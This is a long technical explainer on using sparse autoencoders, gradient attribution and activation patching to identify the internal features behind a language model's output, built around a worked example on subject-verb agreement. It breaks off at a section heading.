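# Sparse autoencoders for finding the features behind a model's output, compared with attribution and causal methods

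## What it means to find the features behind an output

A language model turns a text into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), computing a very large number of intermediate values along the way. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those values to work out how a model arrives at its output. A common task is to find the internal parts that caused one particular output.

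Several kinds of tool can help find the features behind an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that represents the model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate how much each part of the model influenced the output. Causal methods change a part and measure how the output changes.

### Inside the model

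Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector begins as a representation of the token alone, and each layer then reads it and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, for instance from a noun to the place where its verb will go. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the vector at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

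$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are what each attention module and each MLP block added. The formula omits some rescaling steps. Because these terms are added together, researchers can talk about the contribution of one head or one block.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position, and a neuron is one coordinate of an activation. An MLP block expands its input into a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. The wide hidden vector holds the MLP activations, and the projected vector is the MLP output.

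After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

The running example comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the plural prompt gives logits of 12 for "are" and 9 for "is". The difference is +3, which makes "are" about 20 times ($e^3$) as probable as "is". Suppose the singular prompt gives a logit difference of −3.

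Taking the difference between the two verbs' logits cancels anything that raises both equally. A head that registers "a verb comes next" therefore drops out of the measure, however important it is for writing English. Comparing a pair of prompts is selective in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This comparison reveals the parts of the model that distinguish the two people but hides those that register that the answer is a country. So "the features behind an output" always means the features behind a contrast the researcher chose.

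### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious first step is to look for a neuron that responds to plural subjects. This sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. If that neuron affects the choice of "are", nobody can tell which of its roles was responsible.

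The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features in an activation than the activation has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

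The simplest arrangement they saw shows why a network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions. Two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If only the first is active, the reading for the second comes out negative, and a nonlinearity that cuts off negative values sets it to zero, the correct value. If both are equally active, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is active one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active only one time in ten thousand. This arrangement fails without the nonlinearity, and purely linear versions of the network never stored more features than they had dimensions.

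In a larger network with many overlapping directions, each neuron's axis partly aligns with several of them, which would make the neurons polysemantic. Whether this happens in large language models remains open. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that dictionary methods can find readable features where there is no superposition.

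A separate difficulty is that the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If we rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, the model computes the same thing as before, but every residual-stream neuron has a different meaning. The activations inside an MLP block do have meaningful axes, which researchers call a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, while Mueller and colleagues use it for any coordinate. A claim that "neurons are uninterpretable" may therefore be about MLP activations, MLP outputs or the residual stream, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

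If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, then no choice of axes will separate them. A researcher needs a list with more directions than the activation has dimensions. This list is the dictionary, and an SAE learns it from a large sample of activations. Earlier work had explained behaviours through circuits, small sets of units proposed as the cause, and had built them from neurons and attention heads that people struggled to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from SAE features instead.

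Ideally, some SAE feature in the running example would be active exactly when the subject is plural. But an SAE feature is a direction that helped to reconstruct activations, and standard SAE training does not take verbs or any other output into account, so there is no guarantee that a feature will match a concept a person can name, such as "plural subject". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that a trained SAE is evidence for a sparse way of describing activations, but does not show that this description is the only one or that its features are the concepts the model uses.

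### Units and scores

Mueller and colleagues sort the field by two choices that every researcher makes. The first is which units to treat as possible causes, and the second is which score to use to decide which of those units mattered. Keeping the two choices separate clears up much confusion about SAEs.

| Unit | Where it comes from | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Part of the model | Few to test | Carries many concepts at once |
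| Attention head | Part of the model | Few to test; shows how information moves between tokens | Its output is a whole vector; other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Neuron | Part of the model | Easy to list and test one by one | Often polysemantic |
| SAE feature | Training without labels | Often easier to read | Adds new parameters; reconstruction is imperfect |
| Direction learned from labels | Training on a named concept | Aims straight at the concept | Requires labelled data or a prior hypothesis |

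The score that takes the least compute is activation strength, which ranks units by their values when the model runs on "The parents". It is also the weakest evidence, since a feature that marks the start of a sentence might top the list and be just as active on "The parent", with no effect on the logit difference. A gradient attribution score estimates how much the logit difference would change if a unit changed, and a fixed number of passes through the model gives an estimate for every unit. An exact intervention measures the effect directly by changing the unit and rerunning the model, but it needs one run per unit, which takes a lot of compute with tens of thousands of units. Mueller and colleagues treat gradient scores as local approximations to the effect of a change and do not count them as causal, because computing them does not change any unit.

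An SAE supplies units of analysis, called features, but doesn't identify which of them produced a given output, so anyone using one for that purpose must also score the features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scores the 32,768 features of an SAE for the small model GPT-2 with SHAP, a standard attribution method, and with gradient-based methods. The choice of units is therefore separate from the choice of attribution method, and gradient scores are commonly used with both SAE features and MLP neurons.

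A comparison tells us about the units only if it holds the score fixed, and about the score only if it holds the units fixed. Arora and colleagues did this by ranking several kinds of neuron and several kinds of SAE feature with one gradient method, then ranking them all again with a second. When a study changes the units and the score together, its new method could do better because of either change. The result could also come from the test, for example if it sets removed units to zero instead of to their average value.

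### Two senses of "baseline"

Xie and Al-Moubayed call SAEs the "leading tool" for breaking a language model's representations into interpretable features, so researchers who propose a new way to find features compare it with an SAE as a baseline.

The SAE needs baselines of its own, though: simpler sets of units that take little or no work to obtain, such as the model's own neurons, random directions, or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). If random directions score as well as SAE features on some test, a good score on that test is no evidence that training the SAE found anything. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, even a well-designed metric can give a good score to structure no better than a random baseline.

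A weak baseline can also make an SAE look better than it is. Arora and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with neurons of the MLP output, whose axes are arbitrary, rather than with neurons of the MLP activations. They want every new dictionary method to be compared with MLP-activation neurons.

Interest has since grown in units that take less compute to find. On 9 November 2026, the team behind Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The same post introduced ICA Lens, a toolkit that looks for directions with independent component analysis, a much older statistical method. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, by the toolkit's developers, suggests trying it before training a large SAE.

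### Necessary or sufficient

Even an exact intervention can mislead. Suppose two units, A and B, both switch on when the subject is plural. A later unit, C, sets the logit difference to +3 if at least one is on and to −3 if both are off.

When the model runs on "The parents", switching off A alone leaves the difference at +3 because B is still on. Switching off B alone also leaves it at +3. A researcher who tests units one at a time will measure no effect from either and conclude that neither matters, but switching off both changes the difference to −3. Gradients have the same problem, since a small change in A doesn't affect C while B is on.

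In the opposite test, we run the model on "The parent", where both units are off, and switch on only A. The difference rises from −3 to +3. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the plural verb, and the same is true of B.

Heimersheim and Nanda use this case, an OR gate, alongside an AND gate, in which C needs both units. In an AND gate, switching off either unit breaks the behaviour, while switching on only one in the singular prompt does nothing. Switching units off therefore finds the members of an AND gate, and switching them on finds the members of an OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) runs both kinds of experiment and classifies each connection by which one detects it.

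Real models contain something close to OR gates. In sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads supply the name "Mary". When researchers ablate those heads, backup heads that were not supplying the name begin to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Ablating only the original heads would then show just 30 per cent of their contribution, which is usually enough to detect it but understates its size.

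### Three things called faithfulness

Researchers grade explanations by their "faithfulness". Informally, this means that an explanation should reflect the model's actual reasoning, an idea that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces to Jacovi and Goldberg. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to measure faithfulness for attribution methods alone, and they are not equivalent. Researchers who compare SAEs with other methods use the word for three different measurements.

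- Circuit faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit.
- In a concept swap, a researcher exchanges the units that supposedly hold "plural subject" between two prompts and counts how often the verb changes as predicted, a figure known as interchange intervention accuracy.
- Agreement with measured effects is how well a method's scores for individual units match what happens when someone intervenes on those units.

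These standards can give very different results, as the OR gate shows. If we propose that A and C are the whole circuit and switch off B, the model still gives +3 on "The parents", so circuit faithfulness on that prompt is perfect. If we instead swap the value of A between the two prompts, "The parent" gets "are", as predicted, but "The parents" keeps "are" because B is still on, so the swap works on only one of the two prompts. An attribution method that gives A a score of zero on "The parents" exactly matches the measured effect of switching A off, so it is faithful by the third standard, even though A can produce the plural verb by itself.

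## How a sparse autoencoder is used to explain an output

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Researchers train it on activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. To explain an output, they run the prompt, encode the activation, decide which of the active features matter, and test that choice by changing those features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

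The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of coefficients, one for each feature. The decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Training sets the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $D$ and the constant vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its coefficient and adds the results to $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. One SAE in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, turns activations with 4,096 coordinates into about 64,000 coefficients, of which at most 50 are nonzero.

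The original training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. As Barez and colleagues explain, the sum of the coefficients stands in for the number of active features, which gradient descent can't reduce directly because a tiny change in a coefficient almost never changes the count. Researchers usually fix the length of every feature direction at one. Otherwise, training could halve all the coefficients and double all the directions, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

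The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature with a true strength of 4 accounts for an activation. If the SAE records a strength of $z$, the loss is $(4 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 4 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE records 3.5.

Newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by selecting the active features differently. Suppose the encoder computes 4, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and −2 for five features before applying $\sigma$.

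- ReLU, the original rule, sets negative values to zero and keeps 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. It relies on the penalty to push weak coefficients down to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, so with $k = 3$ it keeps 4, 1 and 0.5. It needs no penalty, but it gives every activation the same number of features, however simple the text. A variant called BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch of activations.
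- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. With every threshold at 0.3 it keeps 4, 1 and 0.5. If the feature at 0.5 had a threshold of 0.7, it would drop out.

The rule for selecting active features affects what a researcher can find. A feature just below the cut-off gets a coefficient of zero, so the reconstruction either loses its contribution or makes it up from other features.

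Most SAEs are trained without regard to the model's output, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune a few of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*. After training the SAEs to reconstruct activations, they added a loss term for these few that penalises changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This favours features that matter to the output.

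### The part without features

An SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly. If we call the difference $e$, the activation is exactly

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

Marks and colleagues found that the error in their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model, made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of activations. Such low figures can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values, so that up to 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction scores well even if it does badly on everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall, but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

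The gap is smaller in SAEs that other teams have released. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction is about twice the overall share. Neither share measures how much the error affects a particular output, because that depends on how later layers process it.

### Choosing where to look

In the running example, a model continues "The parents" with "are". The researcher first picks a layer and a token position. The position is easy to pick here because the model predicts the verb from the last token, "parents". In "The secretaries near the cars", a sentence type used by Marks and colleagues, the model gets the subject's number from "secretaries" but uses it at "cars" to predict the verb. An SAE applied only at the last token would miss the earlier step.

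Different layers contain different kinds of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly tracked input tokens, while those in the last third mostly promoted particular output tokens. Features in between scored low on measures of both, perhaps because they belong to intermediate steps.

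Some properties of a response don't belong to any single token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) examines a response that wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The features of an ordinary SAE, summed over all the tokens, reflected digits and numerical reasoning but not the fact that the answer was wrong. The paper proposes training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole response instead, and the features of this SAE described such overall properties more completely.

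### Three ways to rank features

Encoding an activation may leave 50 or 100 active features, and the researcher has to decide which ones to examine. The simplest rule is to take those with the largest activations. *Qwen-Scope* reports that a model answering an English prompt switched into Chinese. Ranking features by activation on the faulty response revealed a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it stopped the language mixing.

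In other cases, some of the most active features have little to do with the next token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Several of the most active features marked the start of the text. Of the rest, the most active was a relevant feature for people wanting to be alone, but the second most active responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be".

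A second rule is to compare two inputs, or two sets of inputs, and take the features whose activations differ most. This removes features that only mark the start of a text, since they're equally active on both sides. But it doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. The activation of a feature for the exact word "parents" will differ greatly between "The parents" and "The parent", whether or not any later layer uses that feature to choose a verb.

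The same rule can compare two models on one input, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. The features must mean the same thing in both models, so McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for their chat models by adjusting the ones for the base models. But fine-tuning might change how later layers respond to a feature without changing the feature's activation, and ranking features by their difference in activation would miss that change.

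The third rule multiplies each activation by a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference would rise if that feature's coefficient rose slightly, so the product estimates the feature's contribution. OpenAI's latent attribution method is of this kind. Suppose that three features are active on "The parents":

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
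| Family members | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plural nouns | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Groups treated as one, such as "team" | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Error (no label) | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

The "family members" feature has the highest activation, but the "plural nouns" feature contributes the most to the output. It contributes five times as much as "family members" with a quarter of the activation. The "team" feature pushes the output towards "is", which can't be determined from its activation alone.

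The error contributes 0.6, or 24 per cent of the total, which is more than "family members" contributes. The error has no label, so that share is unexplained. The contributions are estimates based on small changes and leave out the constant $b$, so their total need not equal the model's actual logit difference of +3.

Templeton and colleagues ranked features in this way for the prompt about John, using the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Of the top two features, one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to sadness. The researchers also switched off each active feature in turn, and the same two had the largest effects. In their case studies, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.8, so the estimates are good enough for choosing which features to measure.

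Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score of zero to every feature that is off, even when its absence matters. For example, a "singular nouns" feature with a gradient of −1 might have an activation of 3 on "The parent" but be off on "The parents", where it would score zero. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation instead gives (0 − 3) × (−1) = 3, so the feature's absence counts in favour of "are". *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses this version. Both versions still fail when either of two features is enough to produce the output (an OR gate).

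The same paper describes a way to compute these gradients without disturbing the model. It replaces the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \hat{h} - \text{sg}(\hat{h})$$

where "sg" is an instruction to treat $\hat{h}$ as a constant when computing gradients. The two copies of $\hat{h}$ cancel, so the model produces exactly the same output as before, but the gradient can still flow back through the first copy to the features.

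### Labels for triggers and labels for effects

The features in a ranked list are identified only by number until someone labels them. The usual method is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, gave Claude the top 25 examples for each feature. A label made this way describes what activates the feature.

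Other methods describe what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits and lists the tokens the feature promotes. The other raises the feature's activation on random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then summarises the list.

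The two kinds of label can be quite different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature is for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would convey alone.

They tested labels in both roles. To test whether a label described what activates the feature, they had one language model write five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The label passed if the first group gave higher activations on average. To test whether the label described the feature's effects, they generated text with the feature turned up, and again with each of two random features turned up. A second language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

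A feature's label can be based on what triggers the feature or on the feature's effects, and each kind of label generally did better on its own test. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on triggers passed the test of effects about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for labels based on effects. Labels based on both usually did best on both tests.

Arad and colleagues show that the text that activates a feature can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output. One feature in an early layer responded reliably to the word "primary". When they turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a late layer promoted the word "hair", although the tokens that activated it were not words for hair. Few features scored highly both for matching their triggers and for promoting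 the corresponding words.

A researcher who finds a "plural nouns" feature in the running example should therefore check whether its label is based on what activates the feature or on what the feature causes. If it's based on what activates the feature, the label is evidence that the feature responds to plural nouns, but the claim that it makes "are" more likely needs separate evidence. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes labels that map what activates a feature to what the feature then causes.

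Even a label of this kind might not hold in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. They found that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without pushing it in a consistent direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), ranks the kinds of evidence for a feature's label. A few selected examples that activate the feature are weak evidence. Using the label to correctly predict which new examples activate the feature, and which don't, is stronger evidence. The strongest evidence comes from testing the label on difficult near-misses and showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well.

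### One concept, several features

Labels also go wrong when an SAE divides concepts in unexpected ways. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting spreads a concept's contribution over several features, which may leave none of them ranked highly, though it isn't necessarily a fault. Even a large SAE can lack features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

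Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looked for SAE features that tracked each letter. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words. It was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

The direction of the "short" feature contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's direction did. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction and repeated the test, that effect disappeared, so the "short" feature had been supplying the first-letter information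 in place of the main feature.

This happens because the training loss favors using fewer active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE that represented both facts separately would need two active features. Including the letter in the "short" feature requires only one and gives an equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption occurred when one feature appeared only in the presence of another. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

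In our example, a "plural nouns" feature might not activate on "parents", while a feature for that word encodes that it is plural. Attribution could correctly rank the "parents" feature first, but that feature's label wouldn't mention grammatical number. A researcher who looked for the "plural nouns" feature would find it inactive and might wrongly conclude that number didn't affect the output.

### Changing a feature while keeping the error

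The last step is to change a feature and measure the effect on the output. One way is to encode the activation, set one coefficient to zero, decode, and put the result back into the model. This removes the reconstruction error $e$ along with the feature, because the decoder's output doesn't include $e$, so the measurement mixes the two effects.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this. If $z'$ is the edited list of coefficients, add the original error back:

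$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

The second form follows because $h = b + Dz + e$. It alters the activation only along the directions of the features that changed. If no features change, $z' = z$ and the model runs exactly as before.

In the worked example, if we assume for simplicity that the estimated contributions are exact, removing the error lowers the logit difference by 0.6, on top of any effect of the feature.

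| Feature switched off | Change with the error kept | Change with the error lost |
|---|---|---|
| Family members | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Plural nouns | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Groups treated as one | +0.5 | −0.1 |

If the error is lost, the "family members" feature looks two and a half times as important as it is. The measured effect of the "team" feature also changes sign. Switching it off appears to lower the logit difference, as if the feature supported "are", when it actually works against "are".

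As another control, Xie and Al-Moubayed compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so both lack the error. In the example, this gives the right answer for "plural nouns", −2.6 − (−0.6) = −2.0. In a real model, later layers may respond differently to the feature when the error is missing, so this measures a slightly altered model.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally computes, even when the error is kept. They suggest replacing a coefficient with a value that occurs on real inputs, and comparing the edit with others of the same size. In our example, the researcher could set "plural nouns" to its value on "The parent" instead of to zero.

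A feature's measured effect can also depend on chance in the SAE's training. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and ranked each SAE's features by how much damage switching them off caused. In the five most affected models, including GPT-2, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

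They trace this to the single direction that dominates the variance in these models. An SAE can build that direction out of several features whose other components cancel. Each run finds a different set of these features, and switching off one of them upsets the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. They rank features by their effect on the model's overall prediction loss, so it's unclear how far the problem extends to a narrow contrast such as "are" against "is". But a researcher who can train or download a second SAE can at least check whether the important features appear in both.

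### Public suites and laboratory uses

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use published ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main suites of SAEs and adds one for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

| Suite | Models | Activations covered | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |
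| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |

The first three also include transcoders, which imitate what an MLP block computes. Gemma Scope 2 covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. Some of its SAEs were trained from several random starting points, so researchers can run the check for recurring features. It also uses Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption.

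Laboratories differ in how much they now invest in the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, even as it releases its largest suite of tools. The company offers these tools to outside researchers for tracing the sources of hallucinations and diagnosing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI has used SAE features to debug misaligned answers.

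The Qwen team uses SAEs to develop its models as well as to study them. It compares the features that different benchmarks activate to find redundant tests. It also uses features to detect toxic text in several languages and to choose topics for synthetic safety data. During fine-tuning, it penalises the activation of language-specific features to reduce unwanted switching between languages. In reinforcement learning, it amplifies features linked to repetition to produce examples of endless repetition, a rare fault, and then trains the model to avoid it.

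## How attribution and causal methods find what matters

Researchers developed most gradient scores and interventions to study neurons and attention heads, and later applied them to SAE features. Activation patching and its gradient approximations give each unit a score. Path methods show which units influence which others, and distributed alignment search looks for the part of an activation that carries a chosen concept.

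### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent". A researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs it on "The parents" again with one unit set to the value it had on "The parent". Every later layer recomputes its values from there. The change in the output measure is the unit's indirect effect, which Marks and colleagues write as

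$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $x$ is the first prompt, $a'$ is the unit's value on the second prompt, and "do" means the researcher sets the value directly. If patching one neuron lowers the logit difference on "The parents" from +3 to +1, its indirect effect is −2.

The effect is called "indirect" because the prompt influences the output through the unit. It includes all of the unit's influence on the output, whether the unit acts on the logits directly or through later layers.

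The effect depends on the contrast the second prompt creates. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing a name in the John-and-Mary sentence with a random one changes the task to choosing "Mary" over a random name.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP* why testing each unit with a separate run is impractical for large models. On a 1,024-token prompt, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per token position.

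### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If we hold everything else fixed and treat $m$ as a function of one unit's value, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by a straight line:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

Subtracting $m(a)$ from both sides gives the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{AtP}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

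A forward pass runs the model on a prompt, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the output measure with respect to every activation. Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for all units, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the method needs the same three passes for a hundred units as for a billion.

Researchers usually average the scores over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, because a unit with an effect of +2 on one pair and −2 on another would otherwise score zero.

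The straight line is a poor approximation when the function bends between the two values. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and is flat after that. The unit has the value 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so patching it lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 3) = 0 and the unit looks irrelevant. Patching in the other direction, from 0 to 3, has a true effect of +1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (3 − 0) = +3.

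Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a change, so it can miss important queries and keys, the vectors that determine where an attention head attends, when the head's attention weights are saturated. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token barely reacts to a small change in its queries or keys, but a large change can move its attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B for this reason. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

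Kramár and colleagues also found units that attribution patching missed because two effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To make such misses less likely, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute scores.

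### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end with an average over points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$ points, starting at the patched value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{IG}}(a) = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\,a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')}$$

In the example, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. The true average over the whole line is one third, which would give −1. Arora and colleagues place their points one step further, from 0.3 to 3, and would get −0.9. Using more points brings both estimates closer to −1.

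This accuracy takes more compute. Varying a unit also changes the units in later layers, so one run can vary all the units in a layer together, but each layer needs its own runs. With ten steps per layer, a 32-layer model needs 320 forward and backward passes.

A faster version varies the input instead. It moves the token embeddings, the vectors that first represent the tokens, gradually from one prompt to the other and computes every unit's gradient at each step. The number of passes depends only on the number of steps, and Mueller and colleagues use five in *MIB*. This version multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change, which is accurate only if the unit changes at a steady rate. Suppose the unit in our example moves from 0 to 1 in the first half of the steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 1 to 3 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5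 and the total change is 3, so the estimate has a size of 1.5 instead of 1. Arora and colleagues point to an older method, conductance, that avoids this error by multiplying each gradient by the unit's change in that step and adding the results, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1.

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients, a more accurate method, to find their circuits.

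### Relevance patching

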